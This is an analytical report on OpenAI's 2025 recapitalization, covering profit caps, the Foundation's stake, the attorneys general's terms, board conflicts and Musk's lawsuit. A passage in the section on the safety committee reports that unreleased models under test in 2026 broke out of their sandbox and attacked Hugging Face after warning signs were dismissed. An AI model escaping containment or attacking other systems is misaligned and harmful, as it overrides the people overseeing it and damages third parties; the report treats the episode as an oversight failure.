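The example leaves out employees, other investors, the nonprofit's capped stake, the sale of new shares and the wait for payment. With those simplifications, the nonprofit is better off with 26% if OpenAI is an ordinary success, and much better off with the cap if OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in history. The nonprofit gives up 74 cents of every dollar above $100 billion by taking the shares.

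The cap could be worth more than the shares even if enormous success was unlikely. If OpenAI will pay out either $100 billion or $10 trillion, the nonprofit's expected payout is higher under the cap as long as the chance of the larger figure is above about 1 in 280. A charity might still prefer the shares, because an almost certain $26 billion can do more good than a small chance of trillions it would struggle to spend.

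The crossover point for the real OpenAI depends on how much investors and employees could receive before reaching their caps. If they had put in $50 billion under tenfold caps, they could receive up to $500 billion, and the nonprofit would do better under the caps once profits passed about $680 billion. If the caps then rose by 20% a year for ten years, the crossover point would rise to about $4.2 trillion. OpenAI hasn't published the caps, so outsiders cannot tell how much the nonprofit gave up.

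The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a set price. It pays off if the PBC's share price has grown more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year. OpenAI has described the additional equity only as "significant". Suppose the warrant covers a tenth of the company's shares at ten times their 2025 price, and OpenAI issues no new shares. The warrant would add nothing if OpenAI were worth $4 trillion in 2040, but at $10 trillion it would add roughly $500 billion to the $2.6 trillion from the Foundation's 26% stake.

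The coalition Not For Private Gain objected in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025) that the warrant rewards the Foundation for favouring speed when the public might need caution. That is a fair concern, but the old right to profits above the caps had the same defect to a greater degree. It paid the nonprofit only if OpenAI succeeded enormously, whereas the Foundation's 26% stake pays in any profitable future.

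The caps restrained investors more than they restrained the nonprofit. An investor who had reached the cap would gain nothing from pushing OpenAI to earn another trillion dollars. Investors with ordinary shares always gain from more profit, and together with employees, they own nearly three-quarters of the company.

### Whether OpenAI had to change

OpenAI's main defence is that it could not have raised enough money without changing its structure. Its lawyers told California's attorney general that GPT-3 (2020) took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 (2018). Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025, and Meta up to $65 billion. The lawyers also said that many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because of its structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring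 gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring.

The coalition replied that winning the race to AGI was never the charity's purpose. A structure that put the mission first was bound to disadvantage OpenAI somewhat against competitors with no such duty, but the coalition saw that duty as the main reason to prefer that OpenAI, rather than a rival, build AGI. In its April 2025 letter, whose signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, Joseph Stiglitz and Geoffrey Hinton, the coalition added that investors' dislike of unfamiliar profit caps did not explain why the nonprofit had to give up control.

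Events supported this last argument, since OpenAI kept a reduced form of nonprofit control and SoftBank still completed its investment. The case for removing the caps is harder to judge because nobody seems to have tested a simpler or higher cap. Altman's reason for dropping the caps could also support keeping them. If competition makes enormous profits unlikely, the caps would rarely have limited investors' returns, so investors had less reason to demand their removal.

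The investors' conditions are weaker evidence than they appear that OpenAI had to restructure. OpenAI accepted money on terms that let investors withdraw funding or reclaim what they had paid unless it restructured, then cited those terms as a reason to restructure. The coalition asked whether the nonprofit's board had formally approved the terms. Insiders who want a conversion can make it hard to avoid by signing contracts that depend on it. OpenAI may still have had no better offer, since it was competing with companies that could pay for computing out of their own profits.

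### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

Nobody outside OpenAI knew precisely what the nonprofit owned before the exchange. Reuters reported in 2023 that it held about 2% of the equity, along with its right to profits above the caps. The increase from 2% to 26% was less generous than it looks, because the nonprofit gave up that right in return, and the right could have been worth far more than the 2% stake.

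Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* found that even valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. OpenAI was then worth $157 billion. Rose Chan Loui, who directs the nonprofit law programme at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), thought the nonprofit probably had a right to no more than half of future profits, because OpenAI had reported in a tax filing that it had no "controlled entities". That would put the nonprofit's share at $78.5 billion at most. The Foundation ended up with a much smaller percentage, but its stake was worth more than $78.5 billion because OpenAI's valuation had risen.

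Chan Loui's figure is an upper limit, and it leaves out the value of control. Jill Horwitz, another UCLA law professor, who co-wrote the hospital conversion study with Cutler, told Transformer that OpenAI's legal arrangement was very carefully structured. It gave the nonprofit the right to control the company even though the nonprofit held a minority of the profits. Buyers usually pay extra for control of a company, so the December 2024 plan to remove the nonprofit's control without pricing it would have undervalued what the nonprofit held.

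In February 2025 Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, which may have included such a premium. The bid was more than three times the value of the stake the nonprofit was reportedly going to receive, and between 29% and 62% of OpenAI's value, depending on the valuation. But Musk owned a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lawyers dismissed the bid as a sham meant to disrupt OpenAI's fundraising. They also argued that it was irrelevant once the nonprofit was keeping control.

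The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the nonprofit received far too little in the final terms. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports his argument that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz compares the outcome to being mugged by someone who agrees to take only half your money. His estimate assumes that enormous profits are likely and that the caps would have stayed in place long enough to apply to them. If OpenAI would have kept raising or renegotiating the caps, what the nonprofit gave up was worth less.

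The coalition was more cautious. It doubted that the 26% and the warrant together matched the expected value of the nonprofit's old rights, based on the projections OpenAI had shown investors, though it said it would be pleased if they did. It could not check without the terms of the caps and the warrant.

OpenAI says the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. But according to the commentary in Fortune, no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit had received fair value. Both can be true, because advisers can advise a board on a deal without certifying its price. Consumer Reports' model act would have required an independent appraisal. California has a statute on conversions, but OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that earlier attorneys general had relied on provisions that cover health facilities.

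Altman reportedly took no shares in the new company, so he would not have gained directly from a low price. Other employees and investors did hold shares. At a valuation of $500 billion, each percentage point the nonprofit did not receive was worth $5 billion to them.

### Whether any price could have been fair

More fundamentally, the coalition objected to the nonprofit selling control at all. Its members compared the December 2024 plan to a charity for the safe use of nuclear technology selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. A California court reasoned similarly when it held that Queen of Angels Hospital could not stop running a hospital and spend the rent on clinics. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), filed with other nonprofits and labour leaders, went further and asked the attorney general to move OpenAI's charitable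 assets to a nonprofit with an independent board.

OpenAI's lawyers answered that there had been no sale or conversion. They said the charity's main assets were its interests in the capped-profit business, and nobody had diverted those to private use. They also argued that paying employees and investors served the mission by attracting talent and capital. They compared OpenAI to Mozilla, a nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser and also works with for-profit partners.

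Mozilla is a good precedent for a charity that owns a whole business, but OpenAI's nonprofit owns only about a quarter of one. Investors and employees now own most of what the nonprofit built, so OpenAI has in effect converted, though gradually and with the nonprofit keeping the right to choose the directors. Whether that right is worth much depends on the directors who serve on both boards. Before the recapitalization, Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that if OpenAI did not follow the rules for charities, its business arm might put profit ahead of the nonprofit's purpose. They thought it essential for some government authority to stay alert.

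By November 2025 the coalition still called the restructuring contrary to the charity's mission, but considered it a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, mainly because of the terms on safety and the nonprofit's power over the PBC's board. Musk's suit over the change failed in 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late, according to the National Law Review.

The Foundation's tax status affects how soon the public benefits from its shares. Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, explains that it still qualifies as a public charity. It is therefore exempt from the payout rule for private foundations, which would require it to pay out about $6.5 billion a year on holdings of $130 billion. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society from AI's risks, but gave no date for spending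 it.

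## What did the attorneys general secure from OpenAI, and has it been kept?

OpenAI could not safely complete its recapitalization while the attorneys general of Delaware and California might sue to stop it, and both used that leverage to set conditions. Delaware's attorney general had authority because OpenAI had incorporated there, and California's because the charity operated and held assets there.

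California Attorney General Rob Bonta set out his terms in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, on much the same terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

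Neither official publicly vouched for the price. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, but her announcement gave no valuation. Bonta agreed not to object based on what OpenAI had told him, including that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. His agreement also depended on OpenAI having left out no important facts.

### Control of the company

The OpenAI Foundation's power over the PBC's board lasts as long as it holds the Class N shares. While it does, the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that vote on directors. Without these approval rights, the PBC could have given investors a larger block of votes and ended the Foundation's power over the board even while it kept its shares.

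The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares, which would end the Foundation's appointment and approval rights. Directors who did this would still owe a legal duty to the mission, so Bonta could sue them, but he would have to prove that giving up control breached that duty. If the memorandum had banned giving up the shares, he would only have to prove that the directors had done so.

The Foundation must tell Bonta at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Giving up the shares would presumably count as a change of control, though the memorandum does not name it. Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and the 21 days start only once he has all the material facts.

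Even with notice, however, Bonta would have to persuade a court to stop a deal he disliked, and he might have three weeks to prepare. By comparison, Jennings took more than a year to review the recapitalization.

A stock market listing could soon test these terms. AP (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had filed preliminary paperwork for one. A listing would not by itself end the Class N rights, but new investors might press for changes to them. In a review of the restructuring's first year, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive.

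New share issues also make it easier for other shareholders to remove PBC directors against the Foundation's wishes. When the Foundation held 26%, that would have taken about 90% of the other shares. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3% if all of that money bought new shares. Removing directors would then take about 86% of the other shares, and if the stake fell to 10%, it would take 74%.

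### Decisions about safety

Under the PBC's certificate of incorporation, directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can, in effect, approve or reject the PBC's actions in this area. It can require precautions, up to halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The committee's chair, currently Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings. He also receives the information the PBC's directors regularly get, and any safety information they see.

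These are the strongest terms in the agreements, but their limits are unclear. The price of a ChatGPT subscription is plainly a commercial matter and the release of a model that can hack into computer networks is a safety matter, but the share of OpenAI's computing power that goes to safety research could be either. A board document from September 2024 and a contract with the PBC set out the committee's powers in detail, but OpenAI had published neither when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026.

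The rule also keeps profit out of a decision but doesn't require caution. A director who believes humanity will be worse off if a careless rival gets ahead could approve a risky release for the sake of the mission.

### How Bonta could enforce the terms

The memorandum lists no penalties, so OpenAI would owe no fixed sum for complying late or refusing to comply. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which could presumably order OpenAI to do what it agreed to. The only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, so even the promises about the PBC's conduct are formally the nonprofit's. A fine for breaking them would take money from the nonprofit that Bonta is supposed to protect.

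Bonta could already sue directors under charity law for neglecting the mission. The memorandum makes some failures much easier to prove. He would need a long trial to show that directors had neglected humanity's interests, but could quickly show that the PBC had not published its yearly report. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain similarly suggested that oversight might increase in practice even though the nonprofit controlled less of the business. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, an online post about the deal, both attorneys general agreed not to object as long as OpenAI met the conditions, and both kept the right to go to court.

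The memorandum has no end date and can end only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI therefore can't end it alone, but a more accommodating attorney general could agree to end it. Donors and members of the public generally can't enforce it themselves.

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose. "Ensure" is too strong, because the terms rely heavily on the Foundation's directors and on Bonta's successors.

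### The first year, term by term

Not For Private Gain, written by people from two advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, is the fullest public check of the terms. In early September 2026, it reviewed them one at a time and found no clear breach, but rated three as "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule on safety, the PBC's duty to give the Foundation staff and resources, and the requirement that most PBC directors be independent. The table adds what has happened since.

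| Term | Public record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation controls the PBC through Class N shares | Kept |
| The mission in the certificate stays the same | Kept |
| A second nonprofit-only director by 28 October 2026 | Kept, with seven weeks to spare |
| The safety committee can hold up releases | Formally used twice |
| Directors weigh only the mission on safety | In the PBC's certificate, but its use is not visible |
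| Most PBC directors are independent | Depends on the PBC board's own judgment |
| The PBC supplies staff and resources free | Contract unpublished, and no oversight staff visible in September |
| Public report at least once a year | None apparent |
| Regular meetings with the attorney general | No public information |

The report matters because Delaware does not otherwise require a PBC to tell the public how it is serving its stated purpose. Critics expected the first one around late October, the anniversary of the recapitalization, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time, though that argument will weaken with each month.

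The meetings are harder to judge. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter. These meetings could be the most useful part of the arrangement, since officials can ask questions that a published report would leave unanswered. But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta now accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. If he is right, the duty to keep his office informed hasn't secured much cooperation.

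### Paul Christiano and the overlapping boards

In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021, and later founded a nonprofit research group. He also advises the federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and from any matter involving OpenAI. He is a nonvoting observer on the PBC's board.

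*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the deal published about a year after it, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move. The appointment came about seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company. The OpenAI Foundation linked the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general and argued that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

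Whatever its motive, the Foundation did more than the minimum. It could have met the deadline by appointing someone with no expertise in AI safety, but it picked someone who can judge technical safety claims and takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. California required "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could be read as requiring an existing director to leave the PBC's board. Delaware simply required two directors to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and even the *OpenAI Report Card* treats the requirement as met.

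The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. They include David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both in July 2026. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano would need votes from four of those nine to dismiss a PBC director. To replace the whole PBC board, those four would have to vote to remove themselves. LAist quotes Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation on the original arrangement: "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here."

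Kolter and Christiano can attend the PBC's board meetings without being directors of it, which suggests that the Foundation could have directors who know the business from the inside without having them serve on both boards. The memorandum's remedy for the overlap is yearly training for the directors who do serve on both, so that they understand which duty they owe to whom. The PBC's chief compliance officer gives this training with outside lawyers.

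### Whether safety left the mission

The memorandum protects OpenAI's mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, rated this term as met. The *OpenAI Report Card* charges that OpenAI removed safety from its mission as part of the restructuring. OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from the description in its tax filing, but that is not the text the memorandum protects.

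Fortune quotes the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who thinks it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety because neither mission explicitly alludes to it. His point applies more to the short mission statement in the tax filing than to Delaware's description of the mission. The memorandum also sets a separate rule and committee for safety decisions, and requires the PBC to publish OpenAI's Charter, which commits it to long-term safety. OpenAI still describes its mission online as requiring progress on safety as well as capability. Ebrahim's concern is strongest if directors follow the short statement in practice, because a colleague who objected to racing a careless rival could not then point to the word "safely".

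### The safety committee at work

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's suit, that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He said that it had met no pushback. His testimony is good evidence that the committee does not simply approve whatever it receives. But he did not give enough detail to show whether the delays lasted days or months, or whether OpenAI lost anything because of them.

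At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". This is a fair account of who does the research, but an odd description of the nonprofit, because its committee can halt a release.

The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, but by September it had announced none whose job was to oversee the PBC, and it had no chief executive. The committee therefore seemed to consist of part-time directors supervising a company with thousands of employees. It could use the PBC's own staff, but they would be checking their colleagues' work.

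The memorandum requires the PBC to provide, without charge, whatever the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The *OpenAI Report Card* overstates the memorandum when it says that the Foundation must staff the committee properly. If the committee lacks staff, the most likely reason is that the Foundation's directors have not asked for them. The report card also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but elsewhere it says the same four were dissolved over roughly two years, so some must have been dissolved before the restructuring.

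The hardest test of OpenAI's commitments came in the summer of 2026, when it was running tests on unreleased models in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. Not For Private Gain recounts, from OpenAI's reports and the press, that staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the models' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The models then broke out of the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, over a weekend. OpenAI reportedly did not realise for about a week that its own models were responsible.

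This was a serious safety failure, but not clearly a breach of the memorandum. The mission-only rule limits what directors may consider, whereas the known decisions were made by employees below them, who may have misjudged the danger without thinking about profit. The committee had the authority to demand better containment, because its remit covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs, and if nobody did, its power to stop a dangerous model was of little use.

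OpenAI says the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. In August it also paused some training and testing until it could meet stricter security requirements. California Attorney General Bonta has sued both the Foundation and the PBC over the attack, but his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply whether or not a business has signed a memorandum.

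### Insiders' stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

The *OpenAI Report Card* says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a member of both boards, has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The figure comes from a filing in Musk's case, so it is better evidence than a critic's estimate. The largest stake, about $1.7 billion, is in Helion, a fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI.

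About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. According to the report card, Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to look into the contract.

Such deals are more worrying because Altman reportedly owns no shares in OpenAI itself. Suppose he owned 20% of a supplier and OpenAI overpaid it by $100 million. He would gain $20 million and lose nothing on OpenAI shares, while the Foundation would lose $26 million through its 26% stake.

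The report card calls these deals a pattern of self-dealing, which is more than its evidence establishes. The holdings create a motive to overpay, but they don't show that OpenAI overpaid or that the people with shares took part in the decision. OpenAI may also have had few other places to buy the chips and power it needs. The memorandum doesn't ban deals of this kind and only requires "robust" policies on conflicts of interest. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its policy, so outsiders can't tell whether it followed its own rules.

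Directors' outside interests also affect the requirement that most of the PBC's board be independent. Not For Private Gain lists six of the nine PBC directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Apart from Altman and D'Angelo, whose company Quora is a large customer, they are:

- Taylor, who runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models
- Adebayo Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data centre fund
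- Vélez and Vince, who run the banks Nubank and BNY, both customers of OpenAI

If all six ties counted, only three of the nine directors would be independent. But the memorandum lets the PBC's board decide whether they count, and some are more troubling than others. A large bank that buys AI services has little to gain from OpenAI putting profit ahead of safety. Taylor's company depends on OpenAI's models for its products, so he has more reason to care how soon the next model comes out.

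### What the Foundation owns and gives away

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year it had about $167 billion, more than any other American charity, according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Of this, $140.2 billion was its ordinary stake in the PBC and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares.

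Those rights appear to be the warrant, whose size OpenAI had not disclosed. If the filing's values are correct and the $140.2 billion represents 26% of the company, the warrant must cover shares equal to at least 5% of the company, because a right to buy a share can't be worth more than the share.

The Foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.025% of its year-end wealth. That comparison is too harsh, because the Foundation had by then held its new stake for only nine weeks and could not easily sell shares in a private company.

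The record for 2026 is a fairer test. In March the Foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). This is a large increase, but only 0.6% of the Foundation's $167 billion. A private foundation of the same size would have to pay out more than $8 billion a year.

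The memorandum sets no minimum for grants, so the Foundation has not broken a promise to Bonta by giving slowly. It also needed time to hire people who could choose good projects. Waiting has been profitable, since OpenAI's valuation rose about 70% between the recapitalization and March 2026, and a Foundation spokesperson has said the holdings will support its mission. But Altman said in August that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he believes that, he should also think that money to help the world prepare is worth far more now than in ten years.

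It also matters who would have paid otherwise. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic appeared to contribute from their businesses. If the PBC had given $10 million, the Foundation would have borne $2.6 million of it through its 26% stake. When the Foundation gives the $10 million itself, the PBC's other shareholders save $7.4 million.

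## Who has taken legal action against OpenAI, and under which laws?

Elon Musk and many state attorneys general have taken legal action against OpenAI. Only Musk asked a court to decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise, and his case ended in May 2026 without an answer to that question. The states' known claims rely on laws that apply to any company.

| Action | Legal basis | Latest known position |
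|---|---|---|
| *Musk v. Altman*, August 2024 | Breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment | Dismissed as too late; Musk said he would appeal |
| Investigation by 42 states, June 2026 | No joint claim yet | Subpoena served |
| Suits over ChatGPT by at least eight states | In Florida, deceptive practices and public nuisance | Under way in November 2026 |
| Delaware's investigation, reported November 2026 | No claim yet | Subpoena served |
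| California's suit, 16 November 2026 | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Just begun |

### What Musk gave and what he heard back

FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* reproduces a January 2026 ruling by federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers that describes Musk's donations to OpenAI. He gave about $38 million between 2016 and September 2020. Of this, $12.7 million paid for office space, and most of the rest came in quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017. He first gave through YC.org, a charity that took in money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds, which are accounts at another charity where the donor recommends how the money is given but no longer owns it.

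In 2017 the founders began to doubt that donations could pay for AGI. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. On 20 September Musk told them either to leave and start something else or to carry on with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would give no more money until they committed themselves. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman passed on a similar message.

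Brockman was less sure in private. In November he wrote in his personal files that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he meant a for-profit company with a social purpose. He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt", and that Musk would be right to say they had not been honest with him. These notes are good evidence that Brockman doubted the assurances Musk was getting, but they don't show that Musk's gifts came with a binding condition.

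Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying for its offices. Altman sent him draft terms for the capped-profit partnership that August and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. After the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the partnership. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new business. The judge found no evidence that Altman told Musk about that transfer or about the size of the profit cap.

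### How a donor came to be heard

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, then filed a new suit in federal court that August. His main claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust. California law doesn't require a formal trust deed for this, but the donor must have intended to create a trust, handed over property and had a charitable purpose. If Musk's gifts met that test, OpenAI had to use the money on his terms even though it was a corporation. He also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept a benefit they had no right to.

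In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion while the case went on. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" but offered an early trial because of the public interest. Fortune (2025) reports that she was strongly inclined to stop the conversion if there was a trust. Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, told Local News Matters that the decision was really a win for Musk. Two months later, OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and the prospect of losing in court must have added to the pressure from the attorneys general.

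Musk had also asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to join the suit. Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Bonta's office refused because Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public, and because he seemed to want the charity's assets for himself. Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood Musk's $97.4 billion bid, and that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. OpenAI (2025) countersued in April, partly over the bid.

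Musk's motives were a fair reason for the state to stay out of his lawsuit, but they don't affect whether OpenAI broke a promise. Without the state, he needed his own standing to sue, which donors seldom get. OpenAI (2025) argued in an October motion that he had none, because the intermediaries had owned the money by the time it reached OpenAI and a donor could not sue anyway.

Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments in January 2026. She relied on a 1964 decision in which California's Supreme Court let people with a special interest in a charity sue, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to the attorney general. In 2005 a California appeals court applied the same reasoning to let a donor sue after he had endowed a UCLA chair in heart and chest surgery and complained that nobody suitable had filled it. She also cited the latest Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law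 that judges often follow, which lists a trust's creator among the people who can enforce it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that Musk did not lose his standing by giving through an intermediary.

The ruling helps donors who attach specific terms to a gift, but does little for someone who gives $50 to a general appeal. It is one federal trial judge's reading of California law, so other judges don't have to follow it.

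### Each side's case

Musk claimed he gave his money on two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that his lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. Molo questioned Brockman about his notes and used Altman's removal in 2023 to challenge Altman's honesty.

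Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to merge it into Tesla. They said he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his gifts were unconditional and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026).

The founding documents only partly support Musk, since they promised open source only "when applicable" and did not forbid a for-profit subsidiary. His September 2017 email was much more explicit about staying a nonprofit. But he had given about $28 million of the $38 million before he left the board five months later, and probably most of that before he wrote the email. It is hard to attach a condition to money already given. Musk had also considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself,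 which makes it less likely that he always saw nonprofit status as essential.

He had a better argument about what happened to the charity's assets. A donor in 2016 could reasonably have expected OpenAI not to move nearly everything it had developed into a business that would pay investors billions. OpenAI says the nonprofit received a stake of equal value and kept control. A court would have had to examine that exchange closely to decide who was right.

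### A verdict on timing

After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. Whether he had sued in time was the first question on the verdict form, so they did not answer the others. The claim against Microsoft for helping OpenAI break the trust failed for the same reason.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. He filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, so a claim that arose before August 2021 was too old. OpenAI pointed out that his direct gifts had ended in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit business in 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the profit caps. That investment did have a cap, though a loose one. He had also complained publicly in September 2020 that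 Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, which makes it hard to believe he suspected nothing before 2021.

The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes her as saying she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk called the decision "a calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, denied that it was technical, saying Musk had held his claims back to use as a weapon against a competitor. Savitt has a point about the delay, but neither the judge nor the jury decided whether the gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it.

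Musk asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and to award $150 billion to a charitable trust rather than to himself. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he also wanted Altman off the board. His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his gifts, about 3,500 times what he gave.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle there, because when he should have known about a breach is a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's factual findings. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

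Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a nonprofit converts in stages. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit was still in charge and that investors' returns were capped. Investors did not hold ordinary shares until 2025, six years later. A donor with less inside knowledge than Musk might persuade a jury that the time limit started later. But the safest way to meet the deadline is to sue at the first worrying step, when there is least harm to show and the case is easiest to lose.

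### What the lawsuit brought into the open

The case did force OpenAI and Microsoft to hand over documents. These revealed, among other things, the limits on Microsoft's returns, which OpenAI had not published.

| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 |

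An OpenAI witness put the overall profit cap at more than $250 billion. The business had to pay out that amount before the nonprofit received the rest, a claim the nonprofit gave up in 2025. If the cap had stayed at $250 billion, the nonprofit would have received more under it than from 26% of the shares once total profits passed about $340 billion. The actual threshold was probably higher, because Microsoft's largest cap was due to rise and later investors would have wanted caps of their own.

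The documents also show that Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft in February 2022. One of its aims was to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk". The tax rule against private benefit exists to keep a charity's resources in charitable use, but the plan cited that risk as a reason to end the charity's control of the business. Fifteen months later, Altman told Congress that the nonprofit's control was one of the safeguards keeping OpenAI to its mission. He may have dropped the plan by then, but Congress would have wanted to know about it.

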